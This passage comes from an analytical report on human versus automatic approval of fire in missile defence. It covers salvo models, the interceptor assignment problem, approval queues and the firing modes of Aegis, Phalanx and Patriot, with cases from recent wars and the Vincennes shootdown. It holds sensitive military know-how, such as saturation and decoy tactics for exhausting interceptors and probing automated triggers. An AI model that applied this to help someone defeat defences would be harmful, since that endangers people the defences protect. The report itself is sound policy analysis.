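Hughes later adds a multiplier between 0 and 1 for the defenders' alertness, which reduces a₃ when a crew is unready or slow to assign its weapons. If the multiplier falls to one half, the three ships can stop only nine missiles, and the salvo of 16 that did nothing before disables all of them. Slow approval would have the same effect. In this model, faster approval helps a great deal when the salvo is close to the fleet's capacity. It makes no difference against a salvo of eight, which even slow crews would stop, or one of 60, which would disable all three ships either way.

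The sharp threshold comes partly from Hughes's assumption that no missile gets through until the defence is saturated, and that every well-aimed missile hits after that. Real defences let some missiles through well before that point. Hughes also assumes that the missiles are spread evenly over the targets and that damage is proportional to hits.

Hughes's model is a good guide to which quantities matter, but he did not offer it as a forecast. He describes a 1990 thesis by T. R. Beall, who found that simple equations could reproduce historical sea battles if he entered what had happened, such as which ships fired and how often they hit. Without those facts, Hughes writes, a model of any complexity has no predictive power. A planner therefore can't use his model to show that a particular fleet needs automatic fire.

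### Which interceptor takes which missile

Hughes's a₃ takes for granted that the ships share out their shots sensibly. Operations researchers call that task the weapon-target assignment problem. In the standard form, which *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) sets out, the defence chooses a plan that makes this sum as small as possible:

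Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vᵢ is the harm missile i would do if it got through, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that one interceptor of type j stops it. The plan is a choice of xᵢⱼ, the number of interceptors of type j to fire at each missile i. Each xᵢⱼ has to be a whole number, and the total for each type can't exceed the stock of that type. The product Π is the chance that every interceptor sent at missile i fails, so the sum is the expected harm.

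Even with only two missiles, the obvious way to assign interceptors can be wrong. Suppose one interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting missile 1 and an 80 per cent chance of hitting missile 2, while another has an 80 per cent chance against missile 1 and 30 per cent against missile 2. A person in a hurry would probably take the 90 per cent shot. That leaves the second interceptor to engage missile 2, and on average 0.8 missiles get through. Swapping the interceptors' targets reduces the average to 0.4.

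With 20 different interceptors and 20 missiles, there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, possible plans. The problem is NP-complete, as *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) notes, so no known method always finds the best plan quickly as the numbers grow. In practice, though, computers do very well. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, an earlier benchmark, reported exact plans for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and nearly optimal ones for 200 of each within a few seconds. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) scaled their method to 10,000 of each on a laptop and found exact answers in seconds to problems that used to take hours.

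In a large raid, only a computer can produce the plan in time, but a person can still approve it. A commander also has to choose the values in the formula, such as how much a hospital is worth compared with a runway. The 2026 paper on infrastructure adds the cost of the weapons as a second quantity to minimise. Its method then produces a range of justifiable plans, in which the more expensive ones let fewer missiles through, and a person has to choose one.

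A defence that has time for several rounds must also decide how much to fire in each. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, studied a defender who fires a fixed number of interceptors per round and learns only at the end of the round which missiles are still flying. They compared elaborate plans with a rule that spreads the shots evenly over the surviving missiles. If all the missiles are equally hard to hit, the even spread is the best plan. If some are harder to hit and the defender's firepower grows at least in proportion to the size of the raid, the even spread needs at most a fixed number of rounds more than the best plan to destroy all the missiles.

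That result is useful to anyone deciding what to delegate, because a commander can predict what an even spread will do. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) instead assigns the interceptors with a large language model, whose choices would be much harder for a commander to predict. Chen and colleagues assume, however, that everything on the list is a threat, so if an airliner is on it, an even spread will assign the airliner a share of the interceptors.

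Sharing one plan across several batteries also saves interceptors. Suppose two batteries have ten interceptors each, every shot has a 70 per cent chance of success, and 20 missiles arrive. With a common plan, each missile gets one shot, and six get through on average. If each battery independently picks ten missiles at random, about five missiles get two shots and five get none, and the average rises to about 8.5. *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory* (2022) found a similar benefit for ships, which needed fewer fire units when they cooperated.

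Many forces don't yet have that common plan. According to an article in War on the Rocks, air defence systems share a picture of the sky but still fight largely as separate units because each interceptor depends on its own battery's sensor. Fixing this requires work on data links and software, and it would help however much decision-making is delegated to machines.

### The approver as a queue

At level 1, one person must approve each shot, so approvals happen one at a time. Suppose 20 missiles come over a ship's horizon together and each approval takes 10 seconds. As in the earlier example, the decision time is about 74 seconds for slow sea-skimming missiles and 13 seconds for fast ones.

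| | Slow missiles (74 s) | Fast missiles (13 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, 10 seconds for each missile | 7 approved | 1 approved |
| Level 1, 5 seconds for each missile | 14 approved | 2 approved |
| Level 2, one 10-second approval of the group | 20 approved | 20 approved |

The five-second row uses a figure from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants at least five seconds to pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. A person who spends those five seconds on each missile separately doesn't have time to deal with the whole raid.

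The interval between missiles matters almost as much as their number. If the slow missiles appear every 10 seconds, the officer can keep up indefinitely. If they appear every 5 seconds, the officer can approve 16 of the 20, but only by skipping some that are already too close. Three officers could approve all 20 slow missiles if the ship had a reliable way of dividing up the screen. The fast missiles would require 20 officers.

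Ten seconds each is probably optimistic under fire. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016), a study of operators who manage several drones, draws on earlier findings that people work more slowly under a heavy load, and it assumes that they also become more likely to ignore a request. Hurrying can also make decisions less accurate. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) treats the accuracy of each decision as depending on the time the operator spends on it, while the tasks still waiting lose value. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) lets the operator skip tasks to keep the queue under control, but in a missile raid, skipping a task would mean that nobody shoots at that missile.

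Level 2, group approval, removes the queue because the officer no longer checks each target individually. The officer can judge whether an attack is under way, whether 20 objects from that direction make sense, and whether friendly aircraft should be nearby, but can't judge whether a particular track is a missile. If each of the 20 tracks has an independent 1 per cent chance of being something else, the chance that at least one is not a missile is about 18 per cent.

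If the missiles are slow, the computer could put 18 clear tracks into one group and hold back the two that fit the pattern least well. Approving the group and then examining those two separately would take 30 of the 74 seconds available. With only 13 seconds, the officer could approve the group but would have no time to examine the doubtful tracks, so the crew would have to decide in advance whether to fire at them.

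The ship may be unable to hit all 20 missiles even if the crew approves firing at all of them. With the three guidance beams described above, a 10-second group approval leaves time to engage all the slow missiles, but allows only three intercepts against the fast ones. Firing without that delay would allow six. This is an argument for level 3, in which the machine fires unless someone stops it, or for approving the group before it comes over the horizon. But whatever the crew did, the ship could not use those beams to intercept at least 14 of the fast missiles, and would need other weapons or other ships to deal with them.

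### Interceptors miss

So far every shot has counted as a hit. If each interceptor instead has a 70 per cent chance of success and the ship fires two at each missile, the chance that both miss is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. Against 20 missiles the ship uses 40 interceptors, and an average of 1.8 missiles get through. The chance of stopping all 20 is 0.91²⁰, or about 15 per cent.

| Interceptors per missile | Interceptors used | Missiles that get through, on average | Chance of stopping all 20 |
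|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6 | Less than 0.1% |
| 2 | 40 | 1.8 | 15% |
| 3 | 60 | 0.5 | 58% |
| 4 | 80 | 0.2 | 85% |

These numbers are the same whether a person or a machine gives permission. They assume that the interceptors fail independently, but a countermeasure that fools one seeker may well fool the next one of the same type. If both interceptors always fail together, firing two is no better than firing one, and six missiles get through.

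Shoot-look-shoot gives the same protection with fewer interceptors. Atkinson and Kress calculate how many it takes in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*. The ship fires one interceptor at each missile, checks the result, and fires a second only if the first missed. If it needs the second shot 30 per cent of the time, then on average it uses 26 interceptors against 20 missiles instead of 40, and the same 1.8 missiles get through.

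The order of salvo sizes also matters. Suppose the ship will fire up to three interceptors at each missile and has time to check only once whether it has hit. Firing one and then two uses about 32 interceptors on average, while firing two and then one uses about 42. Atkinson and Kress cite a proof that, against a single target, the best salvos never get smaller from one round to the next. Their own model favours the defender because it assumes these checks are always right.

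Automation can therefore save interceptors when the time needed for human approval is the only thing preventing a check. This was not the case for the fast sea-skimming missile in the earlier example.

Large salvos are especially hard for interceptors in orbit to stop. The American Physical Society estimates that keeping one interceptor within reach of a single Hwasong-18 would take 1,600 in orbit. If North Korea launched ten missiles together from the same area, the defence would need ten interceptors within reach, and so roughly ten times as many in orbit. Even a defence that can shoot at every missile may not stop them all. In its 2026 cost estimate for a national missile defence, the Congressional Budget Office warned that "'fully engage' is not the same as 'fully defeat'", according to the Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*, and that a full-scale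 attack by a country such as Russia or China could overwhelm the system.

### Simulated raids

De Nijs (2025) simulated a Russian attack on Ämari, an air base in Estonia, for Finabel, an organisation of European land force commanders. A Patriot battery defended the base, which held 34 aircraft, against 34 ballistic and cruise missiles arriving in six waves. Each interceptor had a 41 per cent chance of success, and the battery gave priority to missiles with heavy warheads. Across 10,000 runs, the base lost about 12 aircraft on average.

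De Nijs attributes the losses partly to a shortage of interceptors, but the battery has 24 interceptors in the paper's text and 34 in a table. On average the battery stopped 14 or 15 missiles, which fits 34 shots with a 41 per cent chance of success each, whereas 24 shots would stop about ten. The losses therefore seem to come mainly from the low chance of success. Firing two interceptors at each missile, with the same 41 per cent chance, would cut the number getting through from about 20 to 12 but would use 68 interceptors.

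The simulation has no operator and no approval delay, so slow approval does not explain why the base loses a third of its aircraft. De Nijs was studying hardened shelters, which help protect the base without anyone having to decide whether to fire. Moving four more fighters into shelters saved about half an aircraft per attack, and each empty shelter drew about one missile away from the rest of the base.

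In 2023 researchers at the North University of China published a simulation in which 24 hypersonic missiles sank the American carrier Gerald R. Ford in 20 simulated battles, according to the South China Morning Post. The Asia Times described an attack in three waves that also sank the carrier's five escorts. By Hughes's equation, if each of the six ships took only two hits to disable, at least 12 of the 24 missiles hit, so the fleet stopped no more than 12, or two per ship. If American escorts would do better than that, the simulated outcome is doubtful.

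Army Recognition reported in December 2025 on a leaked American briefing about simulated wars over Taiwan. In these simulations, China fired coordinated salvos from land, sea and air, using satellites, radars and drones to locate targets. According to the briefing, China has up to 600 hypersonic weapons. In contrast, the Lexington Institute (2025) argues that most missiles fired at a carrier would miss or be destroyed, partly because the ship would move miles while they were in the air.

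Much of this disagreement is about whether China could find and follow the carrier well enough to aim. Hughes's model includes a term that reduces the attacker's salvo when its scouting is poor. An American fleet could make China's scouting worse by moving, jamming sensors or spreading out, none of which would require giving up human approval of its own shots.

### Cheap targets that empty the magazine

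An attacker can also overload a defence with targets that aren't worth an interceptor. Suppose a ship has 60 interceptors and faces 20 missiles and 40 decoys, which its radar can't tell apart. Without the decoys, the ship could fire three interceptors at each missile, and on average about 0.5 missiles would get through. With the decoys, a computer that follows a fixed rule of two shots per target uses all 60 interceptors on the first 30 objects. On average only ten of those are missiles, so about 11 of the 20 missiles get through. Firing one interceptor at each object reduces this to six, but either way the ship has no interceptors left for the next wave.

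Two thirds of those interceptors went to decoys. Atkinson and Kress quote a price of $2 million to $10 million per interceptor, so the 40 wasted on decoys cost between $80 million and $400 million. Drones that carry explosives pose a slightly different problem, because the defence can't ignore them.

Both a human operator and an automatic system would waste interceptors if they were shown 60 identical tracks. The automatic system's particular weakness is that it fires faster and responds the same way each time, so an enemy can send a few cheap drones to learn what triggers it and then send many more. Gopalaswamy and Dant raise this problem for Golden Dome, asking what happens once an adversary has learned what makes the system's operators increase the level of automation.

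Better sensors help by ruling out decoys. If the ship could rule out half of them, its 60 interceptors would have 40 objects to cover, and the average number of missiles getting through would fall from six to about four. Jamming and lasers can also save interceptors, but both have limits. Atkinson and Kress point out that a jammed drone may still look like a threat for a while and so draw an unnecessary interceptor. Gopalaswamy and Dant note that a laser has to stay on one target for seconds before it can move to the next. If it needs 5 seconds for each drone, it can deal with 12 a minute.

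Stocks of land-based interceptors are limited too. In 2026, after fighting Iran, the United States had fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors and about 250 THAAD interceptors, according to CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. At two interceptors per target, Patriot could engage fewer than 500 targets and THAAD about 125.

A commander can guard against running out of interceptors by limiting how many the computer may fire under a group approval. The order might allow up to 20 against the present raid, reserve the best ones for ballistic missiles, and require new approval only if more are needed. The computer would still assign each shot within seconds.

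## How existing defences share the decision to fire

Warships already sail with orders that set limits in advance and leave individual shots to a computer. The US Navy installed its first Phalanx gun in 1980 and deployed Aegis in 1983, and the US Army fielded Patriot in 1984. By 2016 at least 30 countries had defences that could fire without waiting for approval, according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study by Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. These systems differ a good deal in who writes the firing rules, who switches on the automatic mode, and how easily a crew can switch it off.

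### Aegis: rules the crew writes

For his later book, *Army of None* (2018), Scharre visited the centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, where the US Navy trains Aegis crews. Aegis follows stored rules, called doctrine, which also govern identification. It has four settings for firing.

In the manual setting, sailors choose the target and carry out each step themselves. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution. In Auto SM, it does more of the work, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. All three are at level 1, approval of each shot, despite the word "auto" in two of the names. Auto-Special is at level 3, because the ship fires at anything that meets the conditions in the doctrine unless someone stops it.

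The captain can apply different settings to different threats at the same time. One rule might put aircraft under Auto SM while another puts cruise missiles, which give less warning, under Auto-Special. The crew would then still have to approve a shot at anything the computer had labelled an aircraft, but the system could fire without their approval at an airliner it had mislabelled as a cruise missile.

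A board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors starts drafting these rules months before a deployment, using the ship's expected missions and intelligence about the region. The captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew switches the rules on with the weapons disabled, to check whether normal traffic would trigger any of them. The crew disables the weapons with a key called the Fire Inhibit Switch. If the key is at red or out of its slot, no current can reach the launchers, whatever command the software sends.

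Only the captain may activate firing doctrine, unless the captain has delegated that power in writing to the officer in charge of the watch. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months in the Gulf with no doctrine active, as long as it was tested and ready. He kept Auto-Special for saturation attacks, with all the rules grouped under one button. The watch has only ten or twelve people, who may be directing fighters and fighting off small boats when the missiles arrive. "You want the man in the loop as much as possible," he said, but a crew can get overwhelmed.

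Galluch's sailors then showed Scharre each setting against a simulated target. In manual, they identified the threat and launched in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time to fire by more than half, and Auto-Special took a few seconds. In the earlier example, a ship had about 74 seconds to decide on a slow sea-skimming missile and 13 on a fast one. The sailors could fire manually within 74 seconds, but Semi-Auto might not be fast enough for the 13-second case, while Auto-Special would be. However, each test used a single target on a training simulator, and the sailors knew it was coming.

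Even in Auto-Special, the setting that sounds most automatic, the officer left the key at red until the target was on the screen, turned it to green for the shot and turned it back as soon as the missile was away. The crew also showed that they could destroy the missile in flight. Used this way, Auto-Special comes close to level 2, group approval, because a person sees the attack before anything can fire. It becomes level 3 only if the key stays at green while the ship waits for targets. A report that a ship "used Auto-Special" would therefore not show how much the crew had delegated.

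### Phalanx: a gun that finds its own targets

According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx can search, detect, evaluate, track, fire and check for a kill by itself. It evaluates an object by how it moves, mainly whether it is fast enough and heading for the ship. The gun's own radar does not read friendly aircraft's identification signals, so the crew has to know what else is nearby before switching to automatic.

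The operator makes that switch under the captain's orders. After that, the size of the gun's magazine limits the damage a mistake can do. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds and the gun fires 4,500 a minute at missiles and aircraft, so the gun runs out after about 20 seconds of firing and the crew has to reload it.

Later versions gave people more to do. The Block 1B model, which the navy first installed in 1999, has a camera and, according to *Last line of defense* by the gun's maker, RTX, control stations where operators can look at a target and identify it before the gun fires. RTX says this lets the gun deal with helicopters and fast boats. Operators have more time to check these targets because they are slower than missiles, and more reason to because they are much easier to confuse with something harmless.

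The army's land version, C-RAM, defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Scharre's 2016 study describes how it automatically tracks incoming rounds and marks off sectors around friendly aircraft where the gun may not fire. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round, checks that the air around it is clear, and presses a button to authorise the shot. This is level 1, even though the gun is almost the same as the naval one and there is very little time. The difference is that the sky over an air base is full of friendly aircraft.

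Some American ships connect their guns, missiles, jammers and decoys through the Ship Self-Defense System. According to a navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, the system can either recommend an engagement to the operators or, in automatic mode, fire the weapons, jam the incoming missile or launch decoys itself. Launching a decoy by mistake only wastes the decoy, so a captain who wants to approve every missile launch has little reason to insist on approving every decoy.

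### Patriot: a switch with two positions

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the battery won't fire until an operator authorises the engagement, which is level 1. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, which is level 3 if the operator has time to do so and level 4 if not. In both modes the crew can abort an interceptor in flight. A separate setting determines whether the computer or a person identifies the target, so an operator who approves every shot may still be relying on the computer's identification.

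John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that an engineer at the main contractor told him the rules for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard needed authorisation to start and then mostly ran the battle itself. Hawley thinks that was reasonable at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where there was little else to hit. Patriot fights lower down, among aircraft, and the army at first instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

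That changed when Patriot began to be used against ballistic missiles. The army started upgrading it for this role in 1988, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched it to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley, who is not an enthusiast for automation, accepts that such an engagement is too complex and too short for a person to take part in every step.

Whether the time is too short for a person to approve each shot depends on the raid. Suppose a battery detects a missile 100 kilometres away, flying at 1.5 kilometres per second, and has to stop it at 20 kilometres. If its interceptors average 1 kilometre per second and tracking takes 10 seconds, the formula used earlier gives the crew about 23 seconds to decide, enough to approve two shots at 10 seconds each. If six missiles arrive together, four get through because the crew has no time to approve shots at them. A group approval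 would cover all six, but Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing and gives operators few chances to influence what it does. So a crew that is too slow for level 1 goes straight to level 3 or 4.

Patriot's operators also have less control over its rules than Aegis crews do. A ship's own officers write its Aegis doctrine for the sea they are about to enter. Scharre's *Army of None* notes that designers had written Patriot's rules years before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that the soldiers at the consoles could choose among only a handful of modes. The soldiers could not easily predict what the system would do in a situation its designers had not thought of.

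After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in that war, the US Air Force took away their authority to engage, even in self-defence. Every shot then needed approval from an Air Force controller. Hawley says that this is often too slow against ballistic missiles and that the restriction effectively took Patriot out of action. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. It was still in place when he wrote in 2017. Patriot's modes therefore don't fully show how much the army delegates, since a battery that can fire automatically may not have permission to.

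Hawley writes that officials treated the requirement for human control as met if someone was at the console, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. His evidence is mostly his own experience, but it covers 35 years, and he had warned the army about this in a 1992 paper.

### Iron Dome and Arrow: the choice not to fire

Israel built Iron Dome against short-range rockets and Arrow against long-range ballistic missiles. Iron Dome's computer predicts where each rocket will land, and the battery does not fire at those heading for open ground. This saves interceptors. It also delegates a decision to the computer, though few people think of it that way. If the prediction is wrong, the rocket hits something that the battery could have protected.

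Israeli soldiers who have served with both systems describe an officer at a console who approves the interception. That would be level 1 for a single missile and level 2 for a raid, which is consistent with the flight times. A ballistic missile takes about 12 minutes to fly from Iran to Israel, so an Arrow crew has time to approve a shot and perhaps to consult a commander. The Israeli towns nearest Gaza get about 15 seconds of warning of a rocket. An officer who took 5 seconds to approve each interception could approve at most three in that time, so a dense raid on those towns would need group approval or an automatic mode.

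| System and mode | Level | Who switches it on or approves, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis: manual, Semi-Auto, Auto SM | 1 | The captain activates the rules and a person acts before each shot |
| Aegis: Auto-Special | 3, or close to 2 if the key stays at red until a raid appears | The captain, or a watch officer with written authority, mainly against saturation |
| Phalanx: automatic | 3, or 4 against fast missiles | The operator, under the captain's orders, when an attack is close |
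| C-RAM | 1 | An operator approves each target |
| Patriot: semi-automatic | 1 | An operator approves each engagement, normally against aircraft |
| Patriot: automatic | 3 or 4 | The crew, mainly against ballistic missiles |
| Iron Dome and Arrow, as crews describe them | 1 or 2 | An officer approves the interception |

### Combat in the Red Sea

These systems have seen more combat since 2023 than in the decades before, and supporters of automation often point to their success. A high interception rate supports giving machines more authority only if the defence was firing automatically and would have done worse with a crew approving its shots. Most combat reports give the number of missiles and drones destroyed, which is not enough to establish either condition.

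The Houthi movement in Yemen began firing at ships and at Israel in October 2023. During one of its larger raids, on 9 January 2024, American and British forces shot down 18 drones, two cruise missiles and a ballistic missile, according to US Central Command. Four warships and fighters from an aircraft carrier shared those 21 targets, so an even split would have given each ship about five at most. The drones were slow enough that a crew could have approved the shots at them one at a time.

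Three weeks later the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a cruise missile that had come within about a mile. If the missile was flying just below the speed of sound, it was about six seconds from the ship. The crew could hardly have identified it, decided and fired by hand in that time, so the Phalanx probably fired automatically, which is a good argument for having that mode. But this was a single missile, close to a warship that was expecting an attack.

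There is less evidence about the rest of the campaign. The title of one news story, *When Houthis fire missiles, these Navy warship officers must make split-second decisions* (2024), could describe a captain approving a single shot or one switching on Auto-Special. In January 2025 the navy said that its ships had fired about 220 defensive missiles and 160 deck-gun shells in 15 months. The missiles alone averaged about 15 a month across all the ships, which suggests that saturation was rare.

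### Iranian salvos, 2024 to 2026

Iran's attacks on Israel were much larger. On the night of 13 April 2024 it launched about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles. Israel's military said that it and its allies had stopped 99 per cent of them. The drones took hours to arrive, which left plenty of time to sort and assign them. American ships fired four to seven SM-3 interceptors, the missile's first use in combat, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?* (2026).

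On 1 October 2024 Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles, this time without drones. Analysts counted more than 30 impacts at one air base, Nevatim, in satellite images. One officer spending 10 seconds on each missile would have needed half an hour to approve 180 shots, but the missiles' flight lasts only about 12 minutes. Israel must therefore have divided the work among several officers, approved shots in groups, let some missiles through or fired automatically. We can't tell which from the number of hits. Israel may also have accepted some of the hits, since a crater in a runway is cheaper to repair than an interceptor is to replace.

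In the war of June 2025, Iran spread its attacks over 12 days, firing about 550 ballistic missiles, an average of 46 a day. Israel put its interception rate at about 86 per cent. Such rates are hard to compare, because a defender can exclude missiles that it ignored because they were heading for open ground. CSIS estimates that American forces fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s. A THAAD battery holds 48 interceptors, so the United States fired enough to fill three of its eight batteries.

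The United States and Iran went to war on 28 February 2026. In the first four days, Iran fired more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles at targets across the region. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth conceded that the United States "can't stop everything" (Toropin and Klepper, 2026). After a week, Iran's drone launches had fallen by 83 per cent and its ballistic missile launches by 90 per cent. American forces were bombing Iran heavily at the time and hit more than 13,000 targets in the 39 days before a ceasefire. CSIS attributes the lower use of interceptors to the fall in launches. Smaller raids give every crew more time, whatever mode its system is in.

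Even in the first four days, Iran's launches averaged about one every two minutes across several countries. That average is a poor measure of the pressure on any one crew, because Iran did not space its launches evenly. To judge whether people could have approved the shots, an analyst would need to know how many missiles reached each battery within the same minute.

In its July 2026 assessment, CSIS describes interception rates as high but not perfect. The attacks that got through caused casualties and extensive damage to bases, but did not reduce what the American-led forces could do. The US Army has intercepted more than 1,400 Iranian missiles and drones in its two most recent conflicts with Iran, according to *Quân đội Mỹ đã đánh chặn hơn 1.400 tên lửa và UAV* (2026), a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For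 Air Defenses* calls this the largest air and missile defence fight in American history.

By late July the army had used roughly 1,500 Patriot interceptors, about two thirds of its pre-war stock, and about 200 of its 452 THAAD interceptors, according to CSIS estimates reported by Stars and Stripes (2026). Dividing these figures by the 1,400 targets would not give the shots per kill, because the 1,400 include targets from 2025 and drones, which American forces mostly shot down with cheaper weapons.

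CSIS warns that the shortage of interceptors may force commanders to take more risks over which missiles to intercept. That weakens the case for automatic fire, because someone has to decide which targets are worth one of the remaining interceptors, and a rule from the first week of the war would use them up too quickly. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) describes how Iran was combining attack drones with advanced ballistic missiles in July. A battery facing such a mixed raid needs different rules for drones and ballistic missiles.

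Some of the later attacks were small enough for a person to approve every shot. On 7 June Iran fired only 11 missiles at Israel, according to *The Array Was Rebuilt, the Salvos Shrank* (Heller, 2026). That evening Israel's military said it had intercepted every launch so far, and the latest salvo had consisted of about two missiles (Ben Kimon, ynet). Larger raids remain possible. In November the United States estimated that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half its pre-war stock, according to *The Intelligence Assessment That Contradicts the Claims of "Destruction"* (Ben Ari, 2026).

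CSIS's studies of the war count interceptors but do not cover firing modes. If the Air Force still controlled Patriot's engagement authority, as it did in 2017, many Patriot launches needed approval from outside the battery. If it had given that authority back, crews may have fired in automatic mode for weeks. The same interception rate would support opposite conclusions about automatic firing in the two cases.

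### Patriot against Kinzhal and Iskander

Ukraine was the first country to use Patriot against a missile that its owner calls hypersonic, Russia's air-launched Kinzhal. A Ukrainian battery shot one down on 4 May 2023, which the Pentagon confirmed. On 16 May Ukraine said it had destroyed six more in one night, which Russia denied.

The Kinzhal is a fast ballistic missile with some ability to manoeuvre, and it slows down as it dives into dense air. Patriot crews engaged it during that final dive, where Wright and Tracy's calculations suggest that Patriot can work. The result doesn't show that Patriot could stop a glider that arrives faster. The US Navy's evidence on hypersonic targets comes from tests such as Stellar Banshee, which Watermolen (2025) cites in *The shield of the fleet* as proof that Aegis can detect and counter them. In Stellar Banshee, held in 2025, the ship tracked a real target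 but fired a simulated interceptor.

Russia then changed its missiles. In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Ukraine was struggling to stop Russian ballistic missiles that manoeuvred instead of following a predictable path. On the night of 28 June 2025 Russia launched 477 drones and decoys and 60 missiles. The missiles included seven Iskander ballistic missiles, and Ukraine's air force reported shooting down one of the seven.

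Saturation could explain that raid, but the months that followed point to another cause. Ukraine stopped 37 per cent of Russia's ballistic missiles in August and 6 per cent in September, according to air force figures that the Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, compiled for the Financial Times. Russia launched fewer of them in September, so Ukrainian crews had less to approve. Slow approval would therefore not explain the fall, but interceptors that cannot follow a late turn would, and so would a shortage of interceptors. By CSIS's count, Ukraine has received more than 600 Patriot interceptors over the whole war.

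Better software might still help by predicting the missile's turns or launching interceptors at a better moment. That would improve the calculation, and an officer could keep approving the shots.

### What kept automatic fire within bounds

Scharre's 2016 study lists what the automatic modes then in service had in common. They defended bases, ships and vehicles with people in them, and they targeted objects such as missiles and aircraft, not people. Their operators could reach the weapon and disable it by hand. Scharre favours keeping human approval wherever time allows, because it stops one error from setting off a series of shots.

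The systems described above have other limits. Phalanx covers a few kilometres and runs out of ammunition after 20 seconds of continuous fire. An Aegis captain switches the rules on for a fight and off afterwards. The crew members have tested the rules in the same waters, and their lives depend on the result, so they have a strong reason to avoid both kinds of mistake.

A defence of a whole continent would lose several of these limits, and interceptors in orbit would lose the most. Operators can't remove a key from a satellite, so an order to stop would have to travel by radio and pass through software, both of which an enemy can attack. Scharre asks what such a weapon should do when it loses contact with its operators. If it holds fire, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the link, but if it carries on, it may fire when nobody can stop it. A ship's crew seldom faces this problem, because a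 cable connects the console to the launcher.

Interceptors in orbit would also cover a far larger area than a ship's defences. A captain can know most of what is flying within a few kilometres of the ship, but the interceptors would pass over every launch site on Earth and aim at rockets above other countries' territory. Their targets would still be objects, but a rocket can carry astronauts.

A boost-phase defence would also have to be ready all the time, because it would have no time to switch anything on after a launch. Galluch could wait for signs of trouble because activation took seconds and his ship had other layers of defence. A government could keep the automatic mode off until a crisis, as a captain does, but the defence would then be of little use against a surprise attack.

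Ground-based layers keep more of the old limits on automatic firing. The interceptors in Alaska and California have crews on site, with 20 minutes or more to use them. Patriot or Aegis batteries near American cities would also have crews and a fairly small area to watch, but they would not have the empty sky that surrounds a warship. The closest precedent for firing near busy air traffic is C-RAM, where the army automated nearly everything but still has a soldier approve each shot.

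## When defences fire on the wrong target

The soldier who approves each C-RAM shot is there to catch mistakes. Accident inquiries and experiments with operators both help show how often people catch them. The inquiries cover real shootdowns, sometimes second by second, but only cases that went wrong. Experimenters can test people on the same task with and without a machine's help, but no lives depend on the participants' decisions.

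### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, but the shot was at level 1 because people approved it. Captain Will Rogers turned a firing key and a sailor pressed a button to authorise the launch. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the crew had the other in automatic mode with a hold on firing.

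Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, compared the crew's testimony with recordings from the ship's computers. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew about the aircraft for roughly the last three minutes and 40 seconds, and a senior reviewer estimated that he had less than a minute to make the final decision. Throughout, the ship was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the consoles.

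The computers had tracked the airliner correctly. They recorded it flying at 0.2 kilometres per second and climbing steadily to about 4,100 metres, inside its assigned air corridor. Its transponder, a radio that answers identification signals, was sending a civilian code. But Rogers's crew told him that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter, descending and speeding up.

The F-14 label came from a single reading. To query an aircraft's transponder, an operator had to set the equipment to a particular distance, and it did not follow the aircraft automatically. The operator left it set on Bandar Abbas, which is also a military airfield, for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The operator announced an F-14, another sailor put that label on the captain's main display, and most of the crew treated it as settled. One officer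 stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this.

The altitude reports were correct until the airliner was about 28 kilometres away. Then a petty officer began to report, with growing urgency, that it was descending. Rogers's air defence adviser passed this on without checking his own console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The large display in front of the captain could not show altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

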